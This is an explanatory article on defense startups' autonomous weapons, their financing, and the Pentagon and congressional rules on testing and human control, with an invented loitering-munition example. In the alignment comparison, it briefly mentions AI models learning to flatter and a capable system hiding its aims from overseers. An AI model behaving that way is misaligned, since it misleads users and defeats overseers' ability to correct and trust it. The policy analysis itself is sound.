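# Venture-backed defense startups and the testing and human control of the autonomous weapons they build

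## The companies, the weapons and what alignment means for them

Venture-backed defense startups are young companies that develop military equipment with money from private investors, often before any government has ordered it. Many of them build autonomous drones, boats and munitions, whose software does part of the work of a pilot, helmsman or gunner. In the United States they sell mainly to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which for decades bought most of its weapons from a few large contractors. Some of the startups' systems can find and attack a target with little or no human input. This raises the question of whether a system does what the people responsible for it intend, which artificial intelligence researchers call alignment.

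Defense startups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026), compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025, then a record. Anduril and Saronic raised $6.75 billion of the 2026 total, nearly half.

### The main companies

Anduril, based in Costa Mesa, California, is the most valuable of the companies. Its products include the Altius drones, which use the company's Lattice software to recognize and track targets and can operate in teams under a single person. In May 2026 Anduril raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, double its June 2025 valuation, according to The Next Web's *Anduril raises $5bn at $61bn valuation, doubling in eleven months*. Dina (2026) reported in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* that in October Anduril let current and former employees sell some of their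 shares at a price that values the company at about $90 billion. Such a sale brings the company no new money. Anduril's revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion.

Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that flies military aircraft without a pilot. In November 2026 it agreed to buy Echodyne, which makes radars that detect drones, for $5.3 billion, and arranged $2.5 billion of new funding at a valuation of $28.8 billion. The funding consists of $1 billion of ordinary venture equity, $1 billion of structured equity from Blackstone funds and $500 million of debt from JPMorgan (Stanciuc, 2026, *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*). All of the funding depends on the purchase, which Shield AI expects to complete in early 2027.

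Saronic, founded in 2022 and based in Austin, Texas, builds crewless vessels. Its largest so far is the 180-foot Marauder. In March 2026 the company raised $1.75 billion at a valuation of $9.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Saronic raises $1.75B at $9.25B valuation to gear up autonomous ship production* (2026).

Helsing, of Munich, is Europe's best-funded defense startup. It began in 2021 with software for analyzing battlefield data and later moved into autonomous strike drones, which it supplies to Ukraine with German government funding. In July 2026 it raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, a week after Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion (Reuters, *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion*).

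None of these companies trades on a stock exchange. Each company's valuation is the share price in its latest private deal multiplied by its number of shares. It therefore reflects the price a small group of investors agreed to pay and is a poor measure of how well the company's products work.

### How venture finance works for a weapons maker

A venture fund buys newly issued shares in a young company, which spends the money on engineers and factories. After a year or two the company sells more shares, at a higher price if things have gone well. Each sale is called a round, and rounds are lettered in order, starting with Series A and Series B. Saronic, for example, raised $175 million in its Series B in July 2024 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Saronic in US$175 Million Series B Financing* (2024). If that valuation includes the new money, as is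 usual, the investors received 17.5 percent of the company. Saronic says it raised a Series C of $600 million at a $4 billion valuation in 2025. By its Series D in March 2026, its valuation had risen more than ninefold in about twenty months. A round's letter is now a less reliable guide to its size than it once was. UForce, another defense company, raised $700 million in its Series A, according to Law360's *Defense Tech UForce Valued At $6B After $700M Funding*.

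These companies' revenues are much smaller than their valuations. The research firm Sacra, in *$200M drone boats for Operation Epic Fury* (2026), estimated Saronic's revenue at $12.5 million in 2024 and $200 million in 2025. Saronic's valuation is about 46 times the 2025 figure. Anduril's multiple was about 41 in October. Investors who pay such prices are betting on production orders that mostly do not exist yet, so they have reason to want those orders soon.

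Between funding rounds, a startup's runway is the time until its cash runs out. A company with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month more than it earns has a runway of twelve months. In that time it must win a paying contract, raise another round, or shrink. A test campaign that delays a sale by six months uses up half of that runway.

Startups also often build a weapon first, whereas a large contractor typically develops one after the Pentagon has written a requirement and agreed to pay for the development. Saronic took its 52-foot boat Mirage from initial design to launch in under a year, then began trials on the water at a test site it had paid for itself in Galveston, Texas, according to the company release in Seapower Magazine's *Saronic's Mirage USV Hits the Water* (2026). Building first saves the government money and years, but the company may have settled much of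 what matters for human control, such as what the operator's screen shows and how a stop command reaches the machine, before any government tester sees the design.

A prototype award pays for a few units and a demonstration, often through an other transaction, a contract type exempt from most federal procurement rules. To sell in quantity, a company needs a production contract, which requires a military service that wants the product and a budget line to pay for it. A company can complete a successful prototype and still wait a long time for that budget line while paying salaries. People in the industry call this gap between prototype and production the valley of death. It is a bigger problem for weapons than for most technology because weapons have so few other buyers. Every end user of Shield AI's products so far, for example, has been a government.

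Some companies now move from a first launch to a production contract very fast. Saronic launched its first Marauder around the beginning of June 2026 and had a Navy production contract for the vessel by the end of September. In between, the ship was evaluated at sea in more than 140 scenarios, according to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). The value of that testing depends on how hard the scenarios were and how many of them resembled combat, not just on their number.

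Shield AI's X-BAT, a jet that takes off vertically and flies under AI control, is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Shield AI (2026) reported that the company and the government had together invested $400 million in the aircraft, including $150 million that the Navy added to an existing other transaction agreement. A month later the jet had not yet flown, but the company's chief executive promised a first flight before the end of the year.

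### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons by what they do after a person activates them. Under the directive, which is now being revised, an autonomous weapon can then choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 version said "human operator"; the current one drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. Such weapons predate the current defense startups. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and dives on their source without anyone selecting the particular radar.

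An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can watch it and stop an engagement. For example, a warship's crew has only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, so the ship's defensive gun tracks and fires at them automatically while a sailor monitors it and can halt the firing.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, an operator flies the Switchblade 600, a munition that can circle before it strikes, and picks its target. The munition's guidance then pursues that target even if the radio link drops.

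These boundaries can be unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes a case that depends on the meaning of "specific groups." A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the current definitions do not settle whether they are still attacking the group a human selected or are selecting targets themselves.

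A weapon's category can also depend as much on its users' orders as on its engineering. Anduril has marketed the Altius as a drone that can carry out an entire mission while an operator supervises. But in a 2023 interview recounted by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still approve each attack. The drone could serve as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. A change of procedure, perhaps with a change of software, would move it from the second category to the first. Test results from semi-autonomous use would then be of little use in judging the drone's performance, because the human approval that caught errors would be gone.

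### Four requirements

A weapon is aligned when it acts as its commander intends and within the law, and when people can stop it. This involves four requirements, which are fairly close to the conditions in the public summary of the U.S. Department of Defense directive.

An autonomous weapon must attack what its commander means it to attack. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within an area and period consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. An attack on a person or object that neither of them meant to hit is an unintended engagement, and much of the directive aims to make such attacks rare and limit the damage when they happen.

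The use of an autonomous weapon must also comply with the law of war, the treaties and customary rules that govern armed conflict. Those rules forbid attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The directive places this duty on the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. They can meet it only if they can predict well enough what the weapon will do where they send it. Even a weapon that does what its commander intends can be used unlawfully, because the order itself may be unlawful.

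People must be able to understand the weapon and stop it. Its controls have to show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, report the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The general standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which does not require a human decision on every shot. Radio jamming makes the requirement hard to meet, because a munition that flies on after an enemy has cut its link cannot receive a stop command or request further input. Human control then depends on the limits someone set before launch and on how reliably the software keeps to them.

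Finally, testing has to show all of this before troops use the weapon in combat. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task. Suppose a navy orders a patrol boat whose software must correctly identify nine in ten vessels at two kilometers in daylight. Verification would check whether the software meets that standard, and validation would check whether the standard is good enough for a strait full of fishing boats at night, where an error rate of one in ten could lead the boat to sink a trawler.

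The evidence comes from two stages of testing. In developmental testing, engineers measure the system against its specification, usually under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as possible, against an opponent who jams signals and sets out decoys. The Pentagon has an independent office for operational testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Testing with ordinary troops matters because the directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. A weapon whose target recognizer performs well on a test range can still fail if a tired crew misreads the screen.

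Much of this resembles the alignment of general AI models such as chatbots. Developers train both kinds of software on examples that stand in for what they want, and the software may learn something else. For example, a model trained on people's approval can learn to flatter them, and a recognizer that has mostly seen tanks in open fields may respond partly to the field. Both can fail in conditions unlike their training. Engineers rely heavily on tests because they can seldom tell why a neural network made a decision.

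General models and weapons differ more in their aims. Developers train a general model, which serves a very large public, to refuse requests that would cause serious harm. A weapon serves one chain of command and is meant to cause harm, so a well-aligned weapon harms only what it should. Its task is also narrower, so testers can write down the right answer to most test cases in advance, which is seldom possible for an open-ended assistant. However, an enemy studies the weapon and changes what its sensors detect, and nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Researchers who study general models also worry that a capable system might hide its aims from its overseers. This is a remote concern for a target recognizer, which typically fails by mistaking one object for another.

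The two fields are beginning to overlap. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's general model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Scale AI promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. Just Security finds that such agents don't fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. Evidence on whether the startups' weapons meet the four requirements comes from written rules, contracts, the statistics of testing, official audits, trials, use in war, experiments on human operators, and the companies' incentives and conduct.

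## What Directive 3000.09 requires and how it is being rewritten

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon order that binds the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It affects a company such as Anduril only through what those buyers require of the weapons they purchase. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced the original of November 2012. It covers the design, purchase, testing and combat use of lethal and non-lethal weapons, and expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and systems that are not weapons. Separate software that only recommends targets to a staff officer probably falls under the last exclusion, even if the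 officer then orders a strike based on the recommendation.

### Human judgment and the "human in the loop"

Directive 3000.09 does not require a "human in the loop," a person who decides on each attack before it happens, although many people believe that US policy does. The phrase does not appear in the directive. Military writers also speak of a human "on the loop," who watches the weapon and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop," who can do neither once the weapon is active. The directive permits all three arrangements. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, said the 2023 version does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

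The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment," and senior reviewers look for that judgment in how troops will plan for and use the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise it an hour before an attack, by choosing the area, the time window and the kind of target, without anyone looking at the target itself. The directive's glossary defines technical terms such as "operating state" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment." Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

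One argument for leaving the phrase open is that a single rule would not suit every weapon. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to react, while a munition that searches a valley for half an hour may allow time for a person to approve the strike. But the open wording gives an official little basis for rejecting a weapon. Most of the practical limits come from the more specific requirements around it.

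The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop does have some basis in practice. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, so a military service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to keep a person choosing the targets.

### Two reviews by senior officials

A service that wants an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the service sends its request to the under secretary for policy, who must approve it along with the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of the three officials can block a weapon at either stage. A working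 group supports them, with members from offices including DOT&E, the general counsel's office, the Pentagon's AI office and the Joint Staff.

At the first review the officials judge a design and a set of plans. Under the Department of Defense directive they verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment;
- the design keeps the weapon to its commander's limits of time and area;
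- the way it selects and attacks targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design, including its safety and cybersecurity features, keeps failures rare and limits their consequences;
- plans exist to test it under realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could do;
- for weapons that use AI, plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI;
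- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need evidence that it meets these aims. The evidence must show that the controls, training and doctrine let operators use the weapon lawfully and with appropriate judgment. Tests must have assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior that appears later. The service needs a monitoring scheme to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and lawyers must have finished a full legal review.

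The first review comes before formal development, which suits a traditional program better than a startup's product. Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. For a smaller program, it begins after a preliminary design review. A company that designs a munition with its investors' money may pass that point before any service has asked for the weapon, and the directive has no separate rule for this case. It requires both reviews for a weapon the Pentagon will develop and then field, which suggests that a weapon bought as a finished product needs only the second. If that reading is right, many startup-built weapons would skip the review held while their designs could still be changed cheaply.

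A weapon bought through a fast contract still needs the second review before it is fielded. The directive defines fielding as placing a weapon into operational use or making it available for that use. This applies however the weapon is bought, and the definition specifically includes prototyping efforts. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so troops can try out an autonomous weapon in an exercise before the second approval.

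### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect installations with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, by intercepting attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only materiel targets, which means equipment and not people.
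- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jammer that disables drones would be an example.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles matters most to companies such as Saronic. An armed boat without a crew needs no senior review for a function that detects and fires on approaching drones while an operator ashore watches and can intervene. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, this one does not require the attack to be fast or massive. If the same boat hunted enemy vessels under the same supervision, it would need both approvals.

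A weapon that selects people as targets can qualify for an exemption only if it is semi-autonomous, because the other exemptions cover only materiel. However, their wording does not rule out equipment with people aboard. The Department of Defense leaves the definition of materiel to a separate dictionary of military terms.

When officials decide that a weapon is exempt from review, they must document that decision before development and again before fielding. The military services are responsible for submitting weapons that need review, and the working group advises on doubtful cases when a service asks. The organization that wants the weapon therefore usually makes the first judgment about whether it needs review.

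The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive senior review for weapons that are not exempt. Any of the officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver in cases of "urgent military need." The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate sections that require realistic testing and a legal review of every weapon. On paper, a munition with a waiver must still be tested, but the senior officials do not have to verify the results before troops receive it.

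### What the tests have to show

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons "regardless of the acquisition pathway," so a startup that sells through an other transaction agreement must meet the same standard. Developmental and operational testing must both be realistic, and together with training and doctrine they must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which arises when parts of a system interact. For example, two drones might each avoid collisions correctly but together drift out of the area their commander set.

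A weapon that cannot keep to the limits on time and area must break off the attack or ask an operator, and one with no radio link can only break off. The limits therefore do not require that an operator be able to stop every munition until impact. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. It is unclear whether a munition beyond radio contact would need a link to meet this requirement, or whether software that makes it abort by itself would be enough.

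Changes made to the weapon after the initial operational test need appropriate testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The Department of Defense describes part of this task in terms of operating states and a state transition matrix. An operating state describes the system's status at a given moment, and the matrix lists the states the system can move to from each one.

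A simplified munition might have five states, which are search, track, await approval, attack and break off. Its matrix has a row and a column for each state. An entry of 1 means the software can move directly from the row's state to the column's state, and 0 means it cannot. If a person must approve each attack, the entry from "track" to "attack" is 0, because the only route passes through "await approval." An update that removes the approval step changes that entry to 1. DOT&E may require a new operational test of the whole system after such a change. A new or revised state requires further testing, also at DOT&E's direction.

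Some important changes would not show up in the matrix. If engineers retrain the neural network that recognizes tanks, it may start mistaking tractors for tanks. Every entry would stay the same, because the munition would still search, track and attack in the same order. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but its stated purpose is to protect "critical safety features," a term the glossary does not define. How the duty applies to the retrained network therefore depends largely on whether the service treats it as one of those features.

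The directive sets no pass mark for testing. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also does not specify how many tests are needed for "sufficient confidence." DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programs and others designated for its oversight. If a cheap munition from a young company falls into neither group, the service buying it does the testing and judges the results.

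### One munition in three software versions

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. A startup sells the Army a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. During the example, only the software changes, while the airframe, camera and warhead stay the same.

In version 1, the operator watches the video, selects a vehicle and orders an attack. The munition follows that vehicle and hits it, even if the radio link drops on the way. This is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target. It needs testing and a legal review but no senior review.

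The boundary becomes less clear if the operator selects the vehicle from an earlier reconnaissance picture. The directive still counts a munition that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided troops use tactics that maximize the chance of having only selected targets in its sensor's view. Ten minutes after the picture, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometers, a circle of about 79 square kilometers. A munition that searches the whole circle may find many other vehicles. If it attacks the first one it finds, the operator hasn't really selected that vehicle.

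In version 2, the operator draws a box on a map and chooses a type of target, such as rocket launchers. The munition searches the box, reports what it has found and attacks ten seconds later unless the operator aborts. Choosing a type does not count as selecting a target, because the Department of Defense counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. Version 2 is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It also needs senior review, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defensive uses and this munition searches for targets.

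Version 3 runs the same search with no radio link, perhaps because the enemy jams every frequency it could use. The operator sets the box and a time limit before launch and cannot intervene afterward. This is an autonomous weapon without operator supervision, and it also needs senior review. The directive does not forbid it, but reviewers can no longer rely on an operator to catch a bad target. The case for approval therefore depends on the recognizer, the limits set before launch and whether the munition reliably ends its search when it reaches them.

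| Software | The operator's part after launch | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Picks the target | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Version 2 | Watches and can abort | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required before development and before fielding |
| Version 3 | None | Autonomous, without supervision | Required before development and before fielding |

In version 1 of the software, the weapon attacks only on command, while in version 2 it attacks unless commanded not to. The update turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The change in code could be small, but the directive expressly requires senior review for such modifications.

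An update from version 2 to version 3 falls under a different rule. An existing approval stops covering a weapon when a change to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it substantially outside what the officials approved. Losing the operator's ability to abort is not on that list. The update to version 3 would very probably need a new review anyway, since it changes the algorithms and is a response to jamming. But the Army would have to decide that the difference is substantial, and the directive has no measure for that. A long series of small updates could change a weapon as much as one large update without any of them obviously requiring a review.

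The company could also deliver all three versions in one package and let the user choose from a menu. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review, but the directive's definitions of the two overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected. A munition that has the version 3 software installed, but whose operators are ordered never to use that software, fits both definitions. The directive's flow chart goes by intended use, so a weapon meant only for semi-autonomous use does not go to senior review.

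Combatant commanders must then keep to that intention, and may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval. This is a legal duty within the chain of command, but if a unit under attack can select an autonomous mode that nobody has tested, obedience to an order may be all that stops it from doing so.

### The criticism and the replies

Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that outsiders cannot tell whether senior review works. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that, seven years after the first directive, "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the process. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Human Rights Watch also called for more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review.

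No reviews are known, possibly because the services had no weapon that required one, conducted reviews in secret, or classified doubtful weapons as semi-autonomous. Public evidence from that period is not enough to tell which. The directive allows classification by intended use, so classifying doubtful weapons this way would not evade it. But it would mean that a weapon's class can reveal little about what its software can do, as may be the case with Anduril's Altius.

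Human Rights Watch also had a broader complaint, calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive could facilitate the development of these weapons instead of controlling it. The clinic also noted that the United States and other military powers had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty.

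In May 2022, while the revision was under way, Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the policy set out a responsible way to bring autonomy into weapons and that its "fundamental approach" remained sound. The Pentagon took the same position when it published the new version. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core was unchanged and that the department had updated the text because of changes in technology, its own organization and the security environment. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, called the revision the first major policy update since then.

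The critics and Horowitz agree that the directive bans no weapon, but disagree about whether a demanding process is enough without a ban. Horowitz's argument is reasonable if officials apply the process strictly, since the two reviews cover most of the right questions. It is weaker on durability, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, whereas a treaty binds a government until it withdraws. In 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within three months.

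Just Security's July 2026 analysis takes a position between the two. It finds that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the definitions without overhauling them. The cases of the vehicle picked from an old reconnaissance picture and the munition with an unused autonomous mode suggest this would help. Clearer wording on when a search becomes target selection, and on whether capability or intention decides a weapon's class, would settle many hard cases without changing who approves what.

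### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, covers the use of AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. It also replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's policy on the subject.

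The memorandum contains few instructions about what the new directive should require. The update must make the adoption of AI systems deliberate, keep those systems subject to the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy. Part of that policy favors speed, calling for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for adapting commercial technology. The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment," which is central to the existing directive.

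An official could use this text to defend the existing safeguards, by treating senior review as a way of ensuring controllability, or to weaken them, by treating it as one of the unnecessary barriers. Yearly reviews would let the Pentagon respond faster to new technology than it did between 2012 and 2023, but they would give each administration frequent chances to relax the rules.

One provision requires the government to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A startup could not then send out version 3 of the munition as a routine update without telling the government and getting its approval. But that approval need not come from the senior reviewers, and a program office might give it without recognizing that the weapon had changed class.

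The White House also ordered standardized methods for testing national security AI, due within 120 days, and a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range if money is available. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so some of the new rules may never be public. The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce its terms, including the deadlines, in court.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and requested answers by June 26 (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on US troops by autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons or as a result of AI targeting recommendations, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether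 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization, has staff dedicated to analyzing civilian harm.

Gallego also made a less familiar argument, that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country restricts US access to its bases or airspace. He offered no evidence that any country plans this, but asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility and how it was balancing speed against the danger. Counting only how often a weapon fails by chance can understate this danger, because a flaw that random testing would reveal once in ten thousand flights could appear every time if an enemy knows how to trigger it.

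The memorandum put a little-known policy document at the center of Washington's debate on military AI, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. News coverage up to December 2, 2026, three months after the deadline, contains no new text of the directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The 2023 version is still the latest one available to the public.

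### The defense bills for 2027

Congress could put some of these rules into law so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. It usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that both chambers' versions for 2027 reflect efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The two versions differ considerably in how firmly they check that power for autonomous weapons.

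The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version, S. 4784, on June 10. According to Liang, the provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. They also include substantial parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4. In its text, the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

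The Senate text keeps the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This means operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the weapons perform as expected against adaptive enemies.

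Versions 1 and 2 of the munition could probably meet these requirements with good controls and records. Version 3 has no radio link, so nobody can supervise it after launch, and on a literal reading it would be illegal. That would be a much stricter rule than the directive's, and a surprising one from a committee that wants more autonomous weapons, so the effect would depend on whether supervision includes the limits an operator sets before launch. A munition also destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it has to transmit the required records before impact, which version 3 cannot do.

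The Senate committee would also create an incident repository, a database of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The near misses could be particularly useful. Suppose version 2 picks a wrong target once in 200 flights and operators abort nine out of ten of those attacks. After 2,000 flights, a list of accidents would contain about one unintended engagement, while the repository would contain about ten errors. The Army could also use those ten to estimate how often version 3, which has no operator to catch mistakes, might hit the wrong target. This works only if units report errors they have already corrected, which people usually dislike doing.

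The bill does require a human to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it prohibits the use of autonomy and AI for that decision. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The House bill, H.R. 8800, leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang describes it as less specific and more deferential. It instructs the department to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, and to consider many of the issues in the Senate text. If the House version prevailed, the department could satisfy Congress with a new directive much like the old one, or with a considerably looser one that addressed the listed issues.

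The House text goes beyond the current directive in one respect. Section 1513 covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It would therefore apply to software that suggests targets to people but is not part of a weapon. Such software can matter a great deal even for version 1 of the munition, which is classed as semi-autonomous. If a program has reduced a hundred vehicles on a screen to one recommended target, the operator who selects it has exercised less judgment than that class implies.

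Both bills were caught in a dispute that had little to do with autonomy. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill over the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote to move forward was 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), short of the 60 votes needed. Senators made a new motion on July 27 to take up the bill. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines.

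The House also voted to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the defense bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for the act, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the act reached his desk (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

Before the provisions can become law, negotiators from the two chambers must agree on a single text, in a formal conference or informal talks, and both chambers must pass it. It is unclear where those negotiations stood in early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only documents from the House stage and no joint text, but the committee may not have updated it.

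## How fast defense contracts work and where testing enters

Directive 3000.09 sets one testing standard for all weapons, but for a weapon that needs no senior review, it largely leaves open who checks the results and when during the purchase. A traditional weapons program settles both questions through a long series of formal decisions. Startups mostly sell through a shorter process with fewer such decisions. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that has bought commercial technology since 2015, developed that process with an Army contracting office in 2016. The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and several agencies now have their own versions, according to the DIU briefing *Accelerating Commercial Technology for National Security* (Olson, 2026).

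### One drone from problem statement to production

In this example, the startup behind the invented loitering munition described earlier has not yet sold one. In version 1 of its software, an operator picks the target. In version 2, the munition searches an area marked on the map and attacks what it finds unless the operator aborts. Version 3 searches and attacks in the same way but has no radio link, so the operator cannot abort.

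The process starts when a military unit has a problem. For example, an Army brigade cannot hit vehicles behind a ridge while the enemy jams its radios. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) confirms that a commercial market for a solution exists and posts a problem statement, called an area of interest, on its website. The brigade does not need an approved military requirement first. DIU's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026), which took effect in March, sets the rules for the steps that follow.

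The startup replies with a brief of about five pages or fifteen slides, which includes how much money it has raised or how much it sells. DIU judges whether the idea is relevant, unusual and technically feasible. If the company passes, it gives a pitch with a rough price, a schedule and a list of the intellectual property whose use it wants to restrict. That list affects testing, because if the startup keeps its training images and recognition software to itself, government engineers can test the recognizer only by showing it things and recording what it does.

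The company next submits a full proposal, and an agreements officer negotiates the terms and signs a type of agreement called an "other transaction." Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code authorizes these agreements for prototype projects. Normally, either a "nontraditional" contractor must do a significant part of the work or a third of the cost must come from outside the government. A company is nontraditional if, for at least a year, it has had no Pentagon contract subject to full federal cost accounting rules, so a large company can qualify. Congress's auditors can examine the records if payments exceed $5 million.

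The negotiators also set the standard for later tests, because every agreement must state the conditions for successful completion. If the agreed metrics are range, price and hits on parked trucks, nobody has to measure how often the munition targets a tractor by mistake.

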